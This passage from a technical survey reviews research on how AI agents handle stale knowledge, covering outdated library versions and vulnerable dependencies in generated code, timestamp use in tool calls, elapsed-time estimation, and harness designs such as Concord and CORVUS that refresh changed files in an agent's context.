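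An agent could compensate by trusting recent facts less, but it would have to know how old each fact is. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, Herel, Bartek and Mikolov (2024) took 1,150 events from 2022 and 2023 and tested which of the 24 months models rated most likely for each event. The best model, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, picked the right month for 39.7% of the events. That is much better than the 4% expected from guessing, but too unreliable for deciding which facts to look up.

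Models do much better when the question contains a date that is clearly out of range. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2023 and 2024 on questions such as who was US president in 1712, before the office existed, or who will be president in 2050. The correct response was "Unknown".

| Model | Correct on impossible past dates | Correct on future dates |
|---|---|---|
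| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.4% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4 | 22.2% | 96.3% |

Eleven of the 15 models did better with the past dates, perhaps because a model can't easily tell how far ahead its knowledge reaches. But 2050 is an easy case. Agents usually have trouble with the year or so after their cutoff, and results for that period vary widely. In LLMLagBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions about events after its last break, while the small Gemma 3 4B declined 13% and answered the rest, mostly wrongly. In the study by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of almost every figure from after the measured end of its knowledge, as a careful agent should.

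GPT-5 was much less reliable at recognizing what it did know. It said it didn't know 46% of the figures from before the end of its knowledge, yet it chose the right value for 75% of those. An agent that looked up everything it felt unsure of would therefore make many unnecessary searches, though an unnecessary search does less harm than a missed change. The more serious problem is that most tasks contain no date that could prompt the agent to check. A request to "apply the current tax rate" or to add a library to a project doesn't indicate that the answer changed after the cutoff.

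Looking up a fact helps only if the text the agent finds is current. Zhu and colleagues also gave models a passage from the wrong period along with the question. When the question was about the present and the passage was outdated, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.8%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 54.7% to 38.8%. When the question was about the past and the passage was about the present, GPT-4o took its answer from the passage 14.6% of the time. That rose to 39.6% when the researchers removed the dates from the passage. A search tool that strips the publication date from a page could therefore make it harder for an agent to notice that the page describes another time.

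## Benchmarks of outdated library versions in generated code

Outdated knowledge of software libraries is easier to measure than that of most other subjects, because every release has a number and a date, and researchers can install each release and run the code a model has written for it. The benchmarks all show that models confuse versions, but how often they do so varies widely between tests. Most of the figures come from models that could neither look anything up nor run their code.

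### How a library changes

A library offers other programs a set of functions, known as its API (application programming interface). In a new release, the maintainers may add, rename or remove functions, or change their parameters, the inputs a caller supplies. They may also change what a function returns without changing how it is called. Before removing something, they usually deprecate it, which means it still works for now, often with a warning, but programmers should stop using it.

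Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, give an example from seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. The task was to draw a violin plot in version 0.13.0 with the smoothing bandwidth scaled to 1.5. GPT-4o mini used the parameter `bw`, which the maintainers had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`:

```python
# What GPT-4o mini wrote
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)

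# A call that fits version 0.13.0
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
```

The benchmark's test rejected the first call with a message naming the two new parameters. Outside the benchmark, the call might well have run, since `bw` was only deprecated.

Models learn both the older and newer forms because their training text contains code and tutorials for many releases, and training compresses all of it into one set of weights without keeping the versions apart. As with other recent changes, the training text often contains more examples of the older form.

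However, the older form is sometimes correct. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) collected about 70,000 dependency files, which list the libraries a project needs, and found many projects still using releases that were several years old. An agent has to write for the version in its project, which may be neither the newest nor the one it learned best.

Early studies simply counted deprecated calls. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Chong Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a rate of 25–38% across eight Python libraries, according to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The models tested included GPT-3.5, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

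### Writing for a named version

GitChameleon 2.0 has 328 problems from 26 Python libraries, each based on a documented change that breaks older code. The prompt names the required version, and hidden tests run the model's answer with that version installed. The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. The largest commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48–51% of the problems without tools. Problems that required a newly added feature were the hardest. But the tests also reject code with ordinary mistakes, so the results don't show how many failures came from writing code for the wrong version.

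Cipollone and colleagues separated the two by comparing functions that stayed the same across all tested releases with functions that changed. Their benchmark has about 124,000 questions on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In each question, a model must complete real code, name a function from its description, or recall a function's parameters. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
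|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The models answered without tools or prior reasoning. Three of them scored higher when allowed to reason first, but the gap still widened at the same rate towards newer releases.

The researchers also added information to the code-completion prompt in stages. A description of the missing function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Then adding the required version number brought no measurable gain. They conclude that models are "version-oblivious" but benefit from documentation.

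The description identified the function the original programmer had wanted, so much of the gain may come from a clearer question rather than from better knowledge of the version. The completion test covers about five unchanged functions for every changed one, so the average score would hardly change even if models made good use of the version number.

A newer test, *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026), did find a small benefit. It ran the same 316 tasks with older and newer versions of 13 libraries and varied what the model received. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

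| Information supplied | GPT-OSS-120B, older | GPT-OSS-120B, newer | Kimi K2.5, older | Kimi K2.5, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 26.7 | 36.8 | 31.5 | 41.4 |
| Library name and version | 28.6 | 36.1 | 35.3 | 44.3 |
| Official documentation | 30.8 | 38.0 | 35.6 | 40.4 |
| Installed source code | 33.0 | 39.1 | 37.7 | 46.3 |

Including the version number improved results by two to four points in three of the four columns. Documentation did not reliably improve them further, and for Kimi K2.5 with the newer libraries it gave a worse result than the task alone. The library's source code worked best in every column.

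To supply that code, the researchers' system reads the project's dependency files, finds the matching release of each library and selects the relevant parts. In one task, a competing system given only the project's own files passed a web address to a function in the library w3lib as `base_url`. The parameter was named `baseurl` in the installed version, so the program crashed. With the source code in its context, the model used the right name. Reading the dependency file is therefore necessary, but it gives the agent only a version number, and the agent still has to find out what that version contains.

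### Documentation that contradicts the model's memory

A model may write an outdated call from its training data even when the right documentation is in its context. Ashik and colleagues tested this on eleven models, using 270 changes made to eight Python libraries after December 2023, which was later than the models' cutoffs. Each model had to write a short example for the changed function, given either a brief description of the change or that description and the function's documentation.

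The researchers first had another language model judge whether the code contained any attempt to use the change. They then ran only the code that did.

| Prompt | Code that attempts the change | Share of that code that runs |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

Multiplying the two averages suggests that documentation roughly doubled the share of all examples that both used the change and ran, from about 32% to 62%. Asking the models to reason step by step and then check their code against the documentation raised the share in the last column to about 74%.

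Models had the most trouble with functions whose names, parameters or return types had changed. Even with documentation, only 58% of the code that tried to adopt such a change ran. One likely reason is that these changes are often small, perhaps a single parameter, so most of the call the model remembers still looks right.

Some models ignored the documentation altogether. When asked to demonstrate `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy 2.0 introduced, GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. The code would still run and print the right values.

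These rates probably don't apply to current agents. Ten of the eleven models were open models with at most 34 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o mini. About half of the crashes that remained under the best prompt were also unrelated to the library change. The study is better evidence that supplied text doesn't fully override a model's memory than of how often a large model from 2026 would rely on memory despite that text.

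### Changing the weights instead

Developers can also try to correct what the model has learned, through model editing or unlearning. Model editing makes the replacement call more probable, while unlearning makes the deprecated call less probable without specifying a replacement. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, prefer unlearning because the same code can often continue in several sensible ways. In their example, a model generated five completions for code that checks whether an object has reached its goal. One used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its official replacement, and three used other functions.

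Of eight unlearning methods tested on three models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights, several that strongly suppressed the deprecated calls also made the models worse at other code they had previously written well. The best compromise was gradient difference, which trains the model against examples with the deprecated call while training it to keep its behaviour on other examples.

Unlearning was considerably harder for functions deprecated after a model's cutoff than for those deprecated before it. This is a serious limitation, because a model in use most needs to learn about the later deprecations. Developers would also have to repeat the procedure as libraries change, and a model that has unlearned an old function is less useful to a project that still depends on it.

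Chong Wang and colleagues correct deprecated calls without changing the model's weights. Their software looks for deprecated calls in the model's output, inserts the replacement and lets the model continue from there. This requires an up-to-date list of replacements, but the list is much easier to update than a model.

### Which versions models choose

In these tests, the researchers chose which library version the code had to fit. An agent that adds a new library often has to choose the version itself, as the billing agent did when it picked version 2.3. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. In the main test, the prompt told the models to put a version number beside each imported library but let them choose the version.

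Each model's median choice was a release that came out 9 to 31 months before the model's knowledge cutoff. For GPT-5.4 the lag was about 16 months, which puts its typical choice at around April 2024, almost two years before the model's own release in March 2026. The two extremes, from Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, are less certain because the researchers learned those cutoffs by asking the models, which often misstate them. The choices were also very uniform. Of all the version numbers given for `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, 75% were 2.31.0.

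Old releases have had more time to accumulate known security flaws. Depending on the model, 37–56% of the tasks involved at least one library version with a publicly recorded vulnerability. Across models, 72–91% of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's knowledge cutoff, so newer training data alone would not have prevented most of the exposure.

These percentages are inflated because the researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability and, when a model gave no version, counted the latest release as of February 2026 as its choice. The second practice probably explains why Django 6.0.1, released after most of the models' cutoffs, is the vulnerable version counted most often in their results.

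In a second test, the researchers asked for a separate dependency file instead of comments in the code, and GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6% of the libraries. The result therefore mostly reflects the latest releases, yet 28% of the tasks still involved a known vulnerability, compared with 46% in the main test. The model's own version choices thus seem to account for roughly 18 of those 46 percentage points. Leaving versions unspecified was safer here than asking the model for them, although a project without fixed versions can behave differently from one installation to the next.

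Wang and colleagues tried two remedies in the prompt. One was an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. The other was a list, compiled from a vulnerability database, of each library's newest safe release, or its least affected release if none was safe.

| Model | Tasks with a known vulnerability | With the instruction | With the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
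| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |

The instruction made almost no difference, presumably because the models couldn't recall which flaws affect which versions. An agent with access to a vulnerability database could look this up, but it may need to change more than the version number. For 95% of the vulnerable versions, every release with the same major number (the 2 in 2.31.0) also had a known vulnerability, so getting a safe version would often mean moving to a new major release, where functions are more likely to have changed.

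### Loud and silent failures

Some outdated choices cause visible errors, such as a failed installation or a Python error about a parameter that doesn't exist. Others produce a program that runs but contains a security flaw or returns a different result. An agent that runs its code will see the visible errors and can try again, so benchmarks that give the model no tools overstate how many of these errors would remain in its finished work.

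On a set of 724 tasks with tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7% when it had to name library versions itself and 46% when it was given a list of suitable versions. When it named the versions itself, 611 tasks ended with an error before any test could finish, typically because the libraries wouldn't install. Many of the older releases that models choose need a component that Python 3.12 no longer includes. A coding agent would have seen the installation errors on its first attempt and could have tried to fix them, so the 7% is a poor measure of what it would finally deliver.

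Security flaws are a separate issue from compatibility. To test compatibility on the Stack Overflow questions, Wang and colleagues recorded whether the chosen versions installed and whether the code then passed a type checker, a program that compares calls with the installed library without running the code.

| Model | Passes, no known vulnerability | Passes, known vulnerability | Fails to install or pass |
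|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.9% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.2% | 18.8% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5% | 24.1% | 49.4% |

GPT-5.4 had the fewest visible failures of the ten models but the most code that passed with a known vulnerability. An agent that repaired only what failed to install could end up with more of this vulnerable code.

Changed results are also hard to notice without good tests. When Le-Anh and colleagues supplied the installed source code, errors from undefined names fell from 26 to 4. Failed test checks, which usually meant that the code had run but returned the wrong result, stayed about the same, at 420 compared with 413. Many of these failures were probably ordinary programming mistakes, but none would have shown up in a project without tests.

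Misra and colleagues did test models with tools, though the models date from 2024 and 2025. Letting a model see the error from a visible test and try again raised GPT-4.1's success on the hidden tests from 48.5% to 63.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 48.8% to 65.9%. This is a favourable case, because the tests targeted the change the model had to handle, and an error message like the one in the seaborn example nearly states the answer.

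Retrieved documentation helped less, raising GPT-4.1's score to 58.5%. The search found only about half of the relevant documents, so some of the remaining failures may come from the search rather than from how the model used the documents.

In some cases, web search did not help agents that could not run code. A GPT-4o agent that could search with DuckDuckGo solved 23.9% of the problems, compared with 49.1% for GPT-4o answering directly. When the agent could also run code with the right libraries installed, it solved 33.2%. The same addition raised the score of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent from 41.7% to 55.3%. Claude Code, a coding assistant with internet access and a command line, scored 48.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same as the model without tools.

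Newer agents are probably better at using their tools, but they still have to decide when to use them. Cipollone and colleagues argue that a model looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, though they leave tests of full agents to future work. In their tests, when a model hadn't learned the right function, it mostly used a familiar one that still existed in the required version. Such code can run without an error, so nothing prompts the agent to check the documentation.

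## Experiments on whether agents notice that time has passed

Even without an error message, an agent could treat the passing of time as a reason to check again. If it looked up a hotel's free rooms on Monday and the user asks about them again on Thursday, the old result is still in its context, but the rooms may have been booked since. The agent has to get the time from a timestamp or a clock tool, then use it to decide what to do. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many models can get the time but still fail to use it in their decisions.

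### When people would look again

The main test of this decision is TicToc, by Cheng and colleagues at the University of Maryland, who also introduced the term "temporal blindness". They posted it in October 2025 and have since enlarged it to 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each conversation, the agent calls a tool early on, and the user's last message makes a request that the earlier result could answer. For example, the user may repeat a booking request that failed or ask whether a successful booking still stands.

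Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the last message. These gaps vary around an average that depends on how quickly the information changes.

| Speed of change | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium | Hotel rooms and prices | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
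| Fast | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

Nothing actually changes in these conversations, so the researchers used human judgement as the standard. At least five people rated each version on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool again). The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions with an average rating below 0.5 or above 2.5. People had no clear shared preference on the others, which were almost half of the total. The kept versions form groups of 1,112 and 1,904, but the paper's labels for these groups contradict its scale, so it's unclear in which group people wanted a new call.

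The uncertainty doesn't affect the main score, the normalized alignment rate (NAR), because each group counts for half of it. Suppose people wanted a new call in $n_c$ cases and the agent made one in $h_c$ of them, and that people wanted a direct answer in $n_d$ cases and the agent gave one in $h_d$ of them. Then

$$\text{NAR} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{h_c}{n_c} + \frac{h_d}{n_d}\right)$$

If an agent calls the tool in 14 of 20 cases where people wanted a call, and answers directly in 6 of 10 where they didn't, its hit rates are 70% and 60% and its NAR is 65%. An agent that always calls the tool would do what people wanted in 20 of these 30 cases, but its NAR would be 50%, the same as guessing.

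Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but no model scored above 65%.

If a model used the timestamps as people do, it would call the tool more often after long gaps and less often after short ones. Most models instead called it more often after both. They also called it more often in conversations with more turns, with or without timestamps, even when the time gaps were similar. The models may be treating the number of turns as a sign of how much time has passed, which is unreliable because ten quick messages can take two minutes.

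The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators saw all three sets of timestamps side by side, which made it obvious that the exercise was about time, and the researchers discarded submissions that repeatedly preferred a new call after a short gap but not after a long one. Each model received one version at a time, with nothing to highlight the timestamps. People who read only one version might sometimes have overlooked them too.

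### Why timestamps alone did so little

One possible explanation is that models are bad at subtracting one timestamp from another. To test this, the researchers had the host system write the elapsed time, such as "2 minutes passed", beside the timestamp. Most models did no better, and a few gained one to four points.

Letting the models reason before they answered also made little or no difference. The researchers could read the reasoning of six Qwen3 models, and it rarely mentioned time. Between 1% and 3% of the reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and 9% to 16% contained any word about time, such as "date" or "hour". These models can often solve explicit date problems, but they didn't treat these questions, which were about a hotel room or a share price, as date problems.

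Some models also called the tool after reasoning that they could answer directly. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters did this in 25% of cases, which accounted for 61% of its unnecessary calls. The models with at least 8 billion parameters did it in about 2% of cases, so it can't explain much of their error.

A general reminder in the system prompt that the environment may change and that the agent should keep elapsed time in mind had almost no effect. A longer prompt, with example rules for when a new call is worthwhile, considerably improved o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models.

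Training worked much better. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less probable. They added a margin of $\delta = |S - 1.5|$, where $S$ is the average human rating, to require a wider separation between the two responses when people clearly agreed. They trained five open models with at most 8 billion weights on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly on these new scenarios, so they had learned something more general than a list of which tools to call again. But GPT-4o wrote the conversations in both sets, and the annotators came from the same pool, so the gains may be smaller in real use.

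Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, found a similar effect of training on much simpler decisions, such as whether to reuse a stored result with a given time limit. Before this training, a model with three billion weights chose the right action in 37% of cases, whether or not the prompt stated the elapsed time. After training with prompts that stated it, the model was right in 99%. The researchers mainly wanted to supply elapsed time outside the text, as a number that directly adjusts the model's internal activity. A model trained this way reached 93%, compared with 55% when they set the number to zero. It did poorly on a type of task it had hardly practised (51%), and when the researchers supplied the wrong time, it usually chose the action that fitted that time. They note that ordinary code is more reliable than either method for simple expiry rules.

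### A user who returns after the appointment

TicToc measures whether an agent looks again, but not whether its answer then fits the new date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the answers. In one of its conversations, dated 1 March 2026, a user has booked a health check for 6 May. The agent's notes contain the appointment time, instructions to fast and bring documents, and the user's earlier plan to rest "tonight" and continue the next day. On 5 June, the user returns to the conversation and asks how to arrange the evening, given what the agent already knows.

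The notes still record the booking accurately, but advice on preparing for the appointment is now useless. The agent also doesn't know whether the user attended, missed or moved it. A good answer would suggest something suitable for the evening or ask what happened.

The researchers collected 940 responses to conversations of this kind, covering events such as visa interviews and thesis defences. They tested five "model routes", meaning models reached through a particular commercial service, and made the date available in five ways. In the first, the agent had only a clock tool. In the second, the prompt contained the current date. In the third, the harness inserted a completed clock call before the agent began. In the fourth, the harness inserted a note with the current date, the event's date and the fact that the event's date had passed. In the fifth, the user asked for advice as of a particular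 date.

As a control, the researchers asked the same question the day before the event. Every answer that the automated judge could classify treated the event as still to come, which was correct. The table shows how many answers still treated it as upcoming 30 or 120 days after the event.

| Model | Clock tool only | Date in prompt | Clock result inserted | Relation stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
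| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| All | 73 of 124 (59%) | 32 of 132 (24%) | 48 of 188 (26%) | 0 of 189 |

The totals combine two failures: not looking up the date, and not using it once it is known. The last model, qwen3-vl-plus, called the clock only once in 42 conversations and almost always gave outdated advice, but the error nearly disappeared when it had the date. The other four models, whose reasoning the researchers could read, called the clock in 93.5% of cases when the prompt contained no date and in only 17.9% when it did. These models clearly detected when they needed the date, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B still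 gave outdated advice in most of the conversations where the prompt didn't include it.

Inserting the clock result barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model had nearly always called the clock already. Its errors fell only from 21 to 19 in the 25 conversations that the researchers could match between the two conditions. Across all five models, errors fell from 73 to 32 in 124 matched pairs, but qwen3-vl-plus alone accounted for 25 of the 41 corrected answers. The total therefore overstates how much supplying the time helps some models.

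The reasoning texts clearly show that agents can obtain the time without using it. Su and colleagues examined 346 responses from the four models in which the agent had the current date but was not told how it related to the event's date. In 342 of them, the reasoning stated that the event's date had passed, but 116 of these still ended with advice that treated the event as upcoming. In the health-check conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that 6 May was a month ago, then advised the user to write down the appointment time, check the documents, sleep early and "try again tomorrow". With the same clock reading, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped the old plan and asked which upcoming event the user had in mind.

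A lack of basic date skills doesn't explain these failures. In a separate test that gave the dates explicitly, each of the four models answered at least 69 of 70 questions correctly. With the clock result inserted, the models gave more outdated answers about the expired event after a longer absence, rising from 18 of 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

Su and colleagues conclude that working out the relation between the dates is the main bottleneck, because stating it removed the error. Their other results don't fit this well, since the models had nearly always worked out the relation in their reasoning already. Also, when users asked for advice as of a date 30 days after the event, none of 69 answers treated the event as upcoming, although nobody had stated the relation. The models seem able to compare the dates but often don't use the result in their answers unless the date is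 part of the task. This resembles the tense experiments, in which a date in the prompt changed the stated year but often didn't change the verb tense.

The test's wording probably made the error more likely than in ordinary use. The question included an explicit instruction to use earlier information, which contained a plan for "tonight" that the agent could copy almost word for word. All the conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and the rates varied greatly between models, so the overall 59% is a poor guide to any particular agent. Repeated runs also gave the same classification in only 35 of 48 cases. The automated judging seems less of a concern, since a second model agreed with the first on 366 of 379 answers about whether the event was upcoming.

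Telling an agent that an event's date has passed can also lead it to assume that the user attended. In 102 of the 189 answers where the agent was told this, it used words associated with having completed the event, although nothing in the conversation showed that the user had attended. The researchers counted these answers by searching for keywords, so the total includes answers that mentioned completion only tentatively. Adding a note that the outcome is unknown might help, but they didn't test this.

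A harness can compute how a booking relates to the current date because the record contains a date, but it can't do this for a configuration file or a shared branch, whose contents have no expiry date.

### Telling how long a task has taken

These experiments don't include the most capable agents of late 2026, but *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three of them on their own running time. A model has no direct information about how long it has been running. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains that the same 200 tokens of code might take four seconds on one machine and 20 on another, and the model has no information about which machine it is running on.

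Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long they had taken to finish a task. With a tool that returned the elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. Without the tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was still off by a factor of only 1.07, because an agent's transcript usually contains clues such as timestamps in logs and the duration of tool calls. When the researchers removed these clues, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and was about 2.6 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short closed-book questions. Without those questions, the three agents were typically off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0. An agent that works in a command line can therefore often reconstruct the elapsed time, while a chat assistant whose messages have no timestamps has far fewer clues.

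The researchers also asked agents to work on a task for a fixed period, from about a minute to 60 hours. All three agents could check a clock. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39%, and Fable in 4%. When asked to spend 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable only 1.9 times longer. Astra and Fable behaved roughly the same way when the researchers swapped their harnesses, so the difference comes mainly from the models.

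Fable sometimes didn't check the clock until it was too late. On one question with a 75-second limit, it thought for ten minutes before its first clock check, wrote that it was checking to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. An agent can also meet the requested time without doing useful work. Among the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent slept after apparently finishing in 14 and re-checked earlier work in 74, which may or may not have been useful.

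How an agent learns the time can also matter. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate the terms of a job. Some knew only the total time available, while others received the remaining time at every turn, and the two groups reached different outcomes.

These tests are about deadlines and durations. Astra keeps time well, so it would plausibly also notice that it had last read a file three hours earlier, but none of the tests checked whether it would then read the file again.

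### Checking too often

A developer could avoid many outdated answers by making an agent check its sources before every reply. In TicToc, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B came close to this, calling the tool in nearly every sample even without timestamps. Unnecessary calls take time and money, but the alignment rate counts them only as departures from what people wanted, so it doesn't measure any other harm they may do.

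In one set of experiments, refreshes made the agent more likely to fail. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares refreshing an observation that was still accurate with refreshing one that was two steps out of date. A full refresh queries the environment again and shows the agent the result. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Observation still accurate | Observation two steps old |
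|---|---|---|
| Full refresh | −9.0 | +13.4 |
| Same query, result hidden from the agent | −6.0 | +10.5 |
| New plan without a query | −14.9 | +1.5 |

When the observation was accurate, making the agent plan again without a new reading hurt performance more than a full refresh did. The loss may therefore come mostly from interrupting a plan that was already working. When the observation was old, hiding the query's result from the agent removed little of the gain. The hidden version rescued eight of the ten tasks that a full refresh rescued. Those eight can't have needed the newer information, and perhaps the query helped by delaying the agent's next action until the environment had caught up. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were so few tasks, and the 95% interval for the 13.4-point gain runs from 4.5 to 22.4.

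Checking can also take so long that the new observation is out of date before the agent acts on it. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) shows this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In one task, the model Qwen3.8-27B had to click on a moving balloon. When the balloon moved at two pixels per second, the model hit it in every trial if it kept its original click. If it started again from a new screenshot, it missed in every trial, because the balloon moved away during the second round of computation. At four pixels per second, both methods failed.

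Restarting did work when the balloon jumped 96 pixels and then stayed still, succeeding 99% of the time. For an agent that edits files or makes bookings, a few seconds of extra computation will usually matter less than in this experiment. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely the source is to have changed and how much harm a mistake would do. For the moving balloon, the method that worked at both speeds was to keep the decision to click and have software update only the coordinates just before the click. It succeeded in every trial, but it can't help when the change makes the decision itself wrong.

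## Experiments in which files and facts change after the agent has read them

An agent can have reason to doubt an old result because time has passed, but a colleague may also edit a file one second after the agent reads it, when elapsed time gives no reason for doubt. To study this, researchers change a file or a fact at a chosen moment and check whether the agent's answer or action still fits. In some experiments a message announces the change, in others later events imply it, and in others the agent has to look again without being prompted. Agents often fail in all three cases, and they sometimes take the wrong action even when they have the correct information.

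### Files that change right after a reading

In the web-shop example, an agent wrongly denied free shipping because its copy of the threshold was out of date. To measure how often agents make this kind of error, Liu and colleagues built 40 tasks from HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from several documents. They saved each question's documents as files and altered one or more sentences that the answer depended on, for example by changing a year or a name. As soon as the agent had read an altered file, the test software restored the original, so the agent's context still contained the wrong fact after the file had been corrected.

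The researchers compared four ways of handling the change. In the first, the harness did nothing. In the second, it added a one-line alert, naming the changed file, to the next tool result. In the third, the agent could not answer until it had viewed a diff, which shows the old and new text together. In the fourth, Concord repaired the outdated text in the context. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly. The first column is a control in which the files never changed.

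| Model | No change | Nothing done | Alert | Diff | Text repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

When the harness did nothing, GLM 5.2 typically read the altered sentence, formed an answer from it and gave that answer after the file had changed back. The correct answers in this column don't necessarily mean that an agent noticed the change, because HotpotQA's questions are about Wikipedia articles and the models may have known some answers from training.

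The alert identified the outdated file but did not include the new text, so it helped mainly when the agent read the file again. GLM 5.2 did this in 18 tasks and answered 17 of them correctly. In the other 22 tasks, it answered only six correctly. In 14 of those 22, the alert arrived only when the agent was already trying to submit its answer, so the agent may have treated the work as finished.

The diff removed that step, since the agent had to view the new text before it could answer, but GLM 5.2 still got nine questions wrong. It also used more tokens with the diff, about 663,000 across the 40 tasks, compared with 409,000 when the harness did nothing and 390,000 with Concord's repairs.

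### Repairing the context

Concord repairs a stale observation in three steps, starting with registration. When a tool result enters the context, Concord gives it an identifier and records its source, the part the agent read, the version, and the position of the text in the context. For a file, the version is a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes when they do. Concord also lists, for each source, every tool result that depends on it.

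The second step is invalidation. When a source changes, Concord uses this list to find the affected results, which may be in several agents' contexts. It then compares the changed part with the part each agent read. If an agent has read lines 1 to 50 and line 200 is corrected, the agent's copy remains valid.

In the third step, Concord repairs the results that are no longer valid. It replaces the text directly if the edit is small, and otherwise removes the old text from the context and adds a notice that the agent must read the source again. An edit counts as small if the old and new passages both have $n$ tokens and differ in $d$ of them, where

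$$d \le \max\!\big(2,\; \lfloor n/5 \rfloor\big)$$

or if a measure of text similarity is at least 0.78. In a passage of 25 tokens, up to five can differ. The shop's threshold is a single number, so Concord would simply write 50 where the agent's copy had 100.

This rule measures how much of the text changed, which is a poor guide to how much the change matters. The agent also gets no notice of the direct replacement, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Concord doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions based on a stale observation. The context can therefore contain both the new threshold and a conclusion drawn from the old one.

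The perfect scores came from a small number of tasks that asked for answers rather than actions, and Concord could detect every change in them, so the scores don't show that the problem is solved. Concord currently detects only edits made through one file-editing tool, so it would miss a colleague's edit in an ordinary text editor. The operating system can report such edits to local files. For a remote service, the harness may have to request the current version at intervals, and it can miss a quick change between requests.

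A harness can avoid detecting changes altogether by reloading the files before every step. Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *CORVUS*, tested this with coding agents. In their system, the tool for reading a file only adds the file to a list $S$. Before each call to the model, the harness reads every file $f$ on the list and puts its current text after the history $H$ of earlier steps:

$$C_t = \big(p,\; H_{t-1},\; \{(f,\, \text{read}_t(f)) : f \in S_{t-1}\}\big)$$

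The context thus contains at most one copy of each listed file, and that copy is current when the step begins. In an ordinary harness, each rereading adds another copy. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked on one set of programming tasks, 834 of its 3,207 file reads (26%) repeated an earlier read of the same file. Not all of these were responses to a change. An agent may also reread a file to confirm its own edit, or because the first copy is far back in a long context.

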